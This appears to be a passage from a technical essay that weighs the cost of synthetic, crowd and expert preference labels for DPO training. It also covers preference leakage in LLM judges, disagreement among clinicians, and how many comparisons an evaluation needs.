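Other crowd labels cost less. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports that each human preference in Google's RLAIF study cost $0.67. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimated a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

For each synthetic pair, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a user's message in the voice of a random persona, continued the conversation, and produced two candidates for the last reply. Qwen-3-32B then judged them 32 times, with their order shuffled. The candidate with more votes became the chosen response, and ties were discarded. At a hosting company's published rates, 105,128 helpfulness pairs cost $1,068, or about $0.010 each, and 109,639 summarisation pairs cost $2,124, or about $0.019 each.

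Nearly all of that money (98.5% and 99.4%) went on judging. A single vote on a helpfulness pair cost about $0.0003 and matched the eventual majority 91.9% of the time. With one vote per pair instead of 32, helpfulness pairs would have cost about a twentieth as much. The other 31 votes reduce random errors but don't correct the judge's bias.

The low price also depends on using a small, open judge. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 Pro at $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. Qwen used about 280 input tokens and 390 output tokens for each helpfulness vote. At GPT-5.2 Pro's rates, 32 such votes would cost about $2.30, more than the human label costs.

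### Results at equal cost

On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars. Win rates then levelled off for Llama and Qwen, while Olmo's fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at $1,000. No human source did better than synthetic data at budgets up to $1,000. HelpSteer3, the strongest human source, passed the synthetic peak only at $13,000, and only for Llama and Qwen.

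Budgets of $100 to $1,000 buy 76 to 769 human pairs, or roughly 9,800 to 98,000 synthetic ones. Human data looks much better when the number of pairs is equal. About 9,800 human pairs would cost $13,000, and at that size HelpSteer3 beat any amount of synthetic data on two of the three models. Better labels are one possible reason. Some of the advantage may also come from the models that wrote HelpSteer3's responses, because fine-tuning trains a model to copy the chosen response. Those responses came from 17 models, one with 340 billion parameters, while a single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic responses. Asking people to label the synthetic pairs would have separated the two explanations.

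On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. With human data, the win rates of Olmo and Llama stayed near zero up to $1,000 and rose sharply at $13,000, but Llama still reached only 0.59, against 0.72 with synthetic data. Price doesn't explain this result, because most of the synthetic gain came within the first $100, or about 5,200 pairs, and human data did worse with nearly twice as many. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, since the judge that labelled the synthetic summaries and the judge that scored the final models had largely the same criteria.

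Qwen could already summarise before training, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

| Human summarisation pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

These runs also fine-tuned a base model on the same few hundred summaries, and that step could have caused the poor results. They are therefore not necessarily a warning for a project with 250 expert pairs. Eeyore used its expert pairs only for DPO, after the model had learned its task from thousands of other examples.

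### Is the ceiling in the data?

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the synthetic plateau to the data, since more pairs from the same generator and judge add less and less new information. The length of training is another possible cause. Runs at every budget used two epochs and a batch size of 16, so 76 human pairs gave about 10 DPO updates, $100 of synthetic helpfulness pairs gave about 1,200, and $1,000 gave about 12,000. Ten updates at a learning rate of 5e-6 barely change a model, while 12,000 may well be too many. Giving every run the same number of updates would show how much of Olmo's decline was caused by overtraining.

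The reference responses for helpfulness came from Anthropic's HH dataset and date from 2022. A model that already beats them 88% of the time has little room to show further improvement on this measure.

The team found that the share of answers that end mid-sentence is an easily measured warning sign. For Olmo on helpfulness, it rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the win rate fell. Developers can count these answers at every checkpoint and run a full evaluation when the share jumps, although a steady share doesn't prove that further training is safe.

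Two of the researchers also checked the evaluation judge by labelling 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and with the judge 72% and 76%. On summarisation they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and with the judge 78% and 66%. The judge looks about as reliable as either person, but with 50 comparisons each figure has a standard error of six or seven points, which is too large for a more exact claim. They did not run this check on Qwen-3-32B, which labelled the training pairs.

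### Human datasets of very different quality

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a human source, produced the worst results on helpfulness. It infers preferences from Reddit scores, counting a comment as better if it outscored another on the same post despite appearing later. Models trained on it were less helpful than the untrained model in all three families. Reddit scores depend on humour and visibility as well as usefulness, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. The researchers kept only four question-and-answer forums, pairs in which one score was more than double the other, and one pair per post, but the gap remained.

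HH ranked between SHP and HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from HH. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of early datasets such as HH to the models that wrote the responses and to limited quality control (*HelpSteer3-Preference*). For HelpSteer3, three to five people independently judged each pair and gave a short reason. The team then kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. The weighted kappa of 0.89 was measured after this filtering, so it overstates how well the annotators initially agreed.

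HelpSteer3 almost certainly cost more than $1.30 a pair. In the general subset, a conversation and its two replies total about 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read. A payment of $1.30 split among three to five annotators would give each of them $4 to $6.50 an hour. Banerjee and colleagues tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern at every price, but at a more realistic $5 the winning 10,000 pairs would have cost $50,000.

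### Splitting the money

If a team spends a share α of its budget on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones, the numbers it gets are in the ratio

$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{human}}}{n_{\mathrm{syn}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{\mathrm{syn}}}{c_{\mathrm{human}}}$$

where c is the price of a pair. For helpfulness, a human pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. A 90/10 split therefore gives 9/130, or one human pair for every 14.4 synthetic ones. With $13,000 to spend:

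| Human/synthetic split | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs | Human share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 5,000 | 650,000 | 0.8% |
| 90/10 | 9,000 | 130,000 | 6.5% |
| 95/5 | 9,500 | 65,000 | 13% |
| 99/1 | 9,900 | 13,000 | 43% |

Pooled DPO gives each pair the same weight, so a 90/10 budget split between human and synthetic data gives the human labels only 6.5% of the total weight. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried only splits from 95/5 to 99/1. No mixture beat the better single source on average win rate. On summarisation, the mixed Llama runs scored 0.52 to 0.56, below both human data alone (0.59) and synthetic data alone (0.72).

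Surprisingly, the model trained on human pairs plus good synthetic ones did worse than the model trained on human pairs alone. Models trained on human data wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens and those trained on synthetic data averaged 92, but the mixed model averaged only 37. Pooling the data seems to have made summaries much shorter than either source did alone, so the result may reflect a conflict between the two sources' styles more than a general rule about mixing.

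Each of these mixtures was trained in a single pooled run, so these runs don't show what happens when a team trains on synthetic pairs first and human pairs afterwards. The human pairs were a broad sample, chosen without regard to where the judge was likely to be wrong. Banerjee and colleagues leave small amounts of targeted human data, as well as stronger generators and judges, to future work. The human annotators were not experts as a group, since the team used only HelpSteer3's general subset, which had the lowest entry requirements for annotators.

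### The price of an expert label

Expert pay varies widely. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were earning $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) found listings from $10 to $150 an hour at Mercor, which recruits experts for this kind of work. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed median advertised rates of $37 to $180 an hour for medicine and nursing, depending on the platform, and $20 to $141 for law. At the top end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements for civil rights attorneys.

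The speed of the work matters as much as the hourly rate. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), annotators could rate about 90 pairs of programs an hour, but only six when they had to explain their choices in writing. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) timed people who ranked two long answers to difficult questions at 419 seconds a pair. For legal documents, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, measured a median of 1.92 minutes. At $150 an hour, these speeds give very different prices:

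| Task | Pairs per hour | Price per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rating two programs | 90 | $1.67 |
| Comparing two legal documents | 31 | $4.80 |
| Ranking two long answers | 8.6 | $17.50 |
| Comparing two programs, with written reasons | 6 | $25.00 |

Ten pairs an hour, or $15 a label, is a reasonable figure for careful work. It is close to the average of about $16 in *JudgmentBench*, where 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgements with an estimated value of $48,500. However, half of those judgements were scores against a checklist, which took longer.

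The faster labels may be worth less. Yang, Chen and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs after the researchers had reversed which document was longer. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with its length. This isn't necessarily a bias, since longer legal work is often more thorough. But if lawyers mostly pick the longer document, a team could get much of the same signal from a word count instead of paying for their labels.

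For the $15 that one expert label costs, a team could buy about 1,470 synthetic helpfulness pairs. A set of 250 expert labels, the size of Eeyore's, would cost $3,750. The same money would buy about 368,000 synthetic pairs, more than three times as many as Banerjee and colleagues generated for the task.

Experts can also produce more than one pair from each reading. In the study of text spans, annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked while comparing two answers. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and each rewrite formed a new pair with the original. Marking added 9% to the time and raised the yield from one pair to an average of 10.4. At $150 an hour, that is about $1.80 a pair, although pairs from the same two answers overlap and carry less information than independent pairs.

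### When an expert label is still worth buying

At the start of training, an expert label at $15 would have to improve the model 1,470 times as much as a synthetic pair to be the better purchase. This hurdle falls as synthetic data stops helping. Let g_exp be the gain from one more expert label and g_syn(n) the gain from one more synthetic pair when the team already has n. The expert label is the better buy when

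$$\frac{g_{\mathrm{exp}}}{c_{\mathrm{exp}}} > \frac{g_{\mathrm{syn}}(n)}{c_{\mathrm{syn}}}$$

To see where the switch comes, suppose the win rate climbs from a starting value W₀ towards a ceiling C, and that every τ synthetic pairs close 63% of the remaining gap. The gain from one more pair is then (C − W₀)e^(−n/τ)/τ, and the two sides are equal at

$$n^{*} = \tau\,\log\!\left(\frac{C-W_0}{\tau\,g_{\mathrm{exp}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{c_{\mathrm{syn}}}\right)$$

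This example uses invented values: a start of 0.40, a ceiling of 0.85, τ = 10,000, and a gain of 2.5 points from 250 expert labels. The resulting curve has roughly the same shape as the helpfulness results. The team should switch to expert labels after about 65,000 synthetic pairs, which cost $660. If an expert label cost $1.50, the switch would come at $430, and if it cost $150, at $900. A hundredfold difference in the price of expert labels moves the switching point by less than $500 because the switching point depends on the logarithm of that price. The price would matter more if the curve flattened more slowly.

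Beyond the switching point, synthetic pairs are no longer a serious alternative, so the choice is to pay experts or stop. In the example, 250 labels cost $1,500 per point of win rate, which may be cheap for a clinical product but far too expensive for a hobby project.

The judge's bias gives another way to work out how many labels to buy. Suppose experts and the judge differ by b in how often they prefer replies with some feature, such as a list. More synthetic labels never reduce that error. An estimate from m independent expert labels has a standard error of at most 0.5/√m, so the experts give the better estimate once m exceeds 1/(4b²):

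| Judge's error, b | Expert labels needed | Cost at $15 each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 3 | $45 |
| 10 points | 25 | $375 |
| 5 points | 100 | $1,500 |
| 2 points | 625 | $9,375 |

As with audits, small errors take far more labels than large ones. The table covers one feature at a time and counts only pairs that differ in that feature. A single pair can inform several features at once, which reduces the total number of labels needed, but a team rarely knows in advance which features the judge gets wrong.

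If three in four expert labels only confirm the judge's choice, each correction costs $60. Targeting can lower that figure, which is what RLTHF tries to do. The team must also pay for evaluation: 200 expert comparisons would cost $3,000, almost as much as the 250 training labels.

### Delay, privacy and disagreement

The experts' working hours are a small part of the delay. At ten pairs an hour, ten experts could label 250 pairs in two and a half hours, but a team also has to find the experts, write instructions and check the results. Annotation for Skywork-Reward-V2 took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months. Labelling was also the slowest step in LLaMA-Clinic.

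Privacy can prevent experts from labelling the most useful pairs. Jafari and colleagues wrote all their mental-health prompts themselves, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them, so the psychiatrists never saw a real user's data. However, invented prompts are less realistic. A hospital that wants labels on its own transcripts needs permission to show them to each outside expert. It also needs permission to send them to a judge model on another company's servers, but it can avoid this by running an open judge on its own machines. Confidential data therefore often makes synthetic labels even cheaper relative to expert labels.

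Disagreement between experts is harder to account for in a budget. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers matched the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the documents. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians' agreement on which response was better overall was 65.5%, while a language model matched them 70.3% of the time. On a task like that, another clinician's label may be no closer to the profession's view than a synthetic label.

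A team can pay several experts to judge the same item, which makes the combined rating more reliable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each simulated counselling session. On four of the five scales, a single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26, and averaging over the panel raised it to between 0.79 and 0.84. At $15 a judgement, a panel of that size costs $120 to $150 per item. That can be worth the money for a test set, where each answer has to be dependable. For training, ten labels on ten different pairs usually improve a model more than ten labels on one pair, because they cover more situations.

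The number of people who supply those labels also matters. Suppose individual experts differ from their profession's average by about 10 points in how often they prefer a certain kind of reply. If one expert labels all 250 pairs, the result will be off by about 10 points, however carefully the expert works. If ten experts label 25 pairs each, the typical error from differences in taste falls to about 3 points. The labelling fee is the same, but the team has to recruit and train nine more people.

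## How the result is judged

Suppose a team trains a model on synthetic preferences and then on expert ones, and uses a language model to judge whether the second stage helped. If that judge also labelled the synthetic pairs, it will tend to mark the newer model down wherever the experts overruled its labels, so their corrections will look like errors. Experts reading the same answers could reach the opposite verdict. The problem also affects comparisons between data sources. In Kim and colleagues' work on self-labelling, GPT-4 both rated the seed data and judged the finished models.

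### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on the judge's own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers used SFT to train copies of two base models on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained models against one another on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

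The leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the one it gets from its rival's teacher:

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\overline W_i}{\overline W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\overline W_j}{\overline W_j}\right),\qquad \overline W_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Here W_ij is student i's win rate when teacher j is the judge, and the average for student j has the same form. If the two students are equally good, a score of 20% means each wins 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher.

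The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, but this doesn't show that those two judges are unbiased, because the score would also be zero if they had the same preferences.

Li and colleagues then used the GPT-4o and Gemini students to vary how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation of the judge to the data's author | Leakage score |
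|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Author is a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second and third rows complicate the choice of judge. A model trained on another model's answers passed on nearly all of the bias, so an open labeller from a different company may still carry GPT-4o's preferences if that company trained it on GPT-4o's output.

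These figures come from SFT. In a separate test of DPO, the student wrote both responses and the teacher only chose between them, which is closer to an ordinary synthetic preference stage. The score fell to 5.2%. Such a choice probably conveys much less of the teacher's style than a complete answer written by the teacher. LLaMA-Clinic's synthetic stage also used DPO, but Gemini wrote every chosen note, so its risk of leakage may be closer to that of SFT.

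Even a 5.2% bias matters when the expected gain is small. If two students are evenly matched, it means that one student's win rate is about 52.6% with one judge and 47.4% with the other. A similar bias against the expert-trained model would make a true win rate of 52% look like 49%.

Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, yet a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. On human-labelled pairs, changing the judge's prompt did not reduce its bias, but adjusting its scores using a held-out set cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Leakage rose steadily with the share of synthetic data, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

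### Later tests of related judges

A judge can favour its own family even without any shared training data. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open model families by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. No judge saw its own answers. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in other families, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The more obvious method, comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look heavily biased largely because Qwen wrote better answers.

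Judges assigned about twice the per-token probability to text from their own family, and controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found the same kind of bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral, so its size probably depends on the models and the method.

Models also favour their own answers on medical questions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from clinicians and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias.

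In a later study of leakage, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on dental-hygiene coaching written by Claude. No judge met the study's criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. The criterion was strict, since leakage had to appear in both student models with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judges also scored one response at a time on coarse scales, which could hide a small effect.

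### The infertility-care study

An unrelated evaluator can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training or prompting a model to plan fertility treatment, using 8,201 patient records from one Chinese hospital. Given a patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound report and history, the model had to give its reasoning and five decisions: the type of infertility, a diagnosis, the treatment, the ovarian stimulation protocol and a starting dose.

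All four versions began with SFT of an 8-billion-parameter medical model. The decisions in the training answers came from the hospital's physicians, but a language model wrote the reasoning, following six examples curated by two senior physicians. One version used only this SFT, and another also added written clinical guidelines to the prompt.

The other two versions were trained further on 1,678 cases, many of them rare or difficult. One used DPO for one epoch at β = 0.3 and a learning rate of 3e-7, with the reference answer as the chosen response and the SFT model's answer as the rejected one. The other used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Its reward counted the decisions, other than the diagnosis, that matched the record, and did not score the reasoning.

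The automatic scores, in per cent, were:

| Version | Average accuracy on infertility type, treatment and protocol | Treatment accuracy | Diagnosis, partial match | Diagnosis, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.69 | 73.81 | 87.45 | 16.08 |
| SFT with guidelines | 75.01 | 74.76 | 87.21 | 16.09 |
| DPO | 76.04 | 75.03 | 41.29 | 4.63 |
| GRPO | 77.14 | 76.49 | 89.40 | 20.32 |

DPO's average accuracy looks normal, but its partial matches on diagnosis fell by more than half. Liu, Long and colleagues suggest that long, largely identical answers diluted the preference signal. The way they built the pairs may also have contributed, because in 300 of the 1,678 cases the SFT model's answer already had the right treatment and protocol, yet DPO still treated it as the worse one.

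Physicians then reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer. They saw the SFT model's answer, GRPO's answer and a third based on the original treatment plan, and picked the best. They chose SFT 51.2% of the time, GRPO 26.2% and the original plan 22.7%. On a five-point scale, they also rated SFT higher for reasoning (4.17 vs. 4.08) and feasibility (4.21 vs. 4.09). Both differences were small but statistically significant. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly, and GRPO had fewer hallucinations (15.0% vs. 18.6%).

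GRPO therefore led on the automatic scores, but the physicians preferred the other model. GRPO's lead was slight, at under half a point on average accuracy and about 22 of some 820 test patients on treatment. The researchers attribute the physicians' choice to GRPO's reward, which covered the final decisions but not the clarity of the explanations. The ratings are consistent with this, though the researchers did not test it by rewarding the reasoning as well. Eeyore's automatic interviewer similarly did not capture how natural the client sounded.

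The physicians never saw the DPO model's answers, so their ratings don't measure the effect of preference optimisation. The reasoning they preferred was also largely synthetic, so their preference is weak evidence for the value of expert-written data.

### How far experts agree

Clinicians are the natural standard for such tasks, but they often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers to questions in their own specialties. Two physicians who judged the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging. Weighted kappa was only 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the five qualities and 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify the answer.

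Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 judgements on whether a model's response met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly over borderline responses. Such cases may be common in stages where experts compare two samples from one model.

Language models sometimes agree with experts about as well as another expert would. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. But agreement varies widely by task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports kappas between models and human annotators ranging from 0.24 to 0.88. One Claude model scored 0.78 when checking medical concepts and 0.24 when the researchers had altered them.

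Feng and colleagues found that model judges usually agreed with physicians on which of four systems was best but ranked the other three differently. The rank correlation with physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. Pooling the judges gave a correlation of −0.07.

Raw agreement can also overstate how good a judge is. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, the model evaluator agreed with clinicians on overall preference 70.3% of the time, but it chose the newly trained model every time, so its kappa was zero. On safety, it matched the clinicians' majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a single clinician.

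Agreement from a second model judge only weakly confirms a result. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), two models that compared replies for coherence had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but one of them had a kappa of 0.21 with the experts on the same task.

### What disagreement does to a few hundred labels

Suppose each expert matches the profession's majority view with probability q, and that their errors are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

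$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If A is 75%, q is about 85%, so about 37 of 250 single labels would contradict the majority view. Even a model that reproduced that view perfectly would match only about 85% of held-out labels, so a score of 80% is only about five points below a perfect model's score.

The same errors pull win rates towards 50%. If the majority view favours the new model on 60% of prompts, individual experts will choose it only 57% of the time. Detecting the smaller difference takes 1/(2A − 1) times as many comparisons, where A is the agreement rate. That is twice as many at 75% agreement and more than three times as many at 65%.

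More labels help only if their errors are independent. In HealthBench, the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so individual leniency mattered little. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists differed from one another consistently, so 250 labels from three such experts would be weak evidence about the profession as a whole. A team may have to decide which clinical approach to train the model to follow.

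### How many comparisons a test needs

To distinguish a true win rate p from 50%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, a team needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent comparisons. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At p = 0.55 the numerator is about 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 gives 28, and squaring that gives about 780. With that many comparisons, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a five-point lead is 2.8 standard errors. The costs below assume $15 a comparison:

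| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | About 3,140 | $47,100 |
| 55% | About 780 | $11,700 |
| 60% | About 195 | $2,900 |
| 65% | About 85 | $1,300 |

Here p is the rate at which individual experts choose the new model, after their disagreements have moved it towards 50%. Ties further increase the number of pairs needed. If experts call 18% of pairs ties, as they did when labelling for Eeyore, a team needs about 950 pairs to get 780 choices.

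Most expert evaluations are much smaller. LLaMA-Clinic's readers saw 40 dialogues, and the infertility study used 100 cases. With 100 comparisons, a team has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Feng and colleagues collected 1,156 ratings, but that is only about 190 for each pair of their four systems.

Comparisons by the same expert aren't fully independent either. If each expert makes m comparisons, and a share ρ of the variation depends on who is judging, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With HealthBench's 2.4% as a rough guide for ρ, 780 comparisons are equivalent to about 270 independent ones if ten experts make them, and about 640 if 78 experts make ten each.

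### Testing the expert stage

A two-stage project should keep the model from the end of its synthetic stage and compare it blind with the final model. Both models answer the same new prompts, and software shuffles the order of the answers. The experts who choose between the answers should not have labelled any training pairs. They should also rate each important quality separately, since the infertility study's physicians saw differences in reasoning and feasibility but not in diagnosis.

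A language model can judge many more prompts, but it should come from a family that did not write, label or filter the training data. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, labelled pairs with a Qwen model and evaluated with one from OpenAI. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) likewise uses one judge to supervise training and an independent one to evaluate. By the same rule, GPT models should not judge Eeyore, because GPT-4o filtered its synthetic pairs, and Gemini models should not judge LLaMA-Clinic.

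The judge should see every pair in both orders, because swapping the answers reversed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs in tests by Awuni and colleagues. The team should also check the judge against its experts on each quality separately, as *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends, because a judge can be reliable on one quality and poor on another.

Before collecting any verdicts, the team has to decide how large an improvement would justify the expert stage. If the minimum is a win rate of 60%, about 200 independent comparisons are enough. A result of 52% would then suggest that the improvement is too small to justify the stage, although the expert labels might still have helped.
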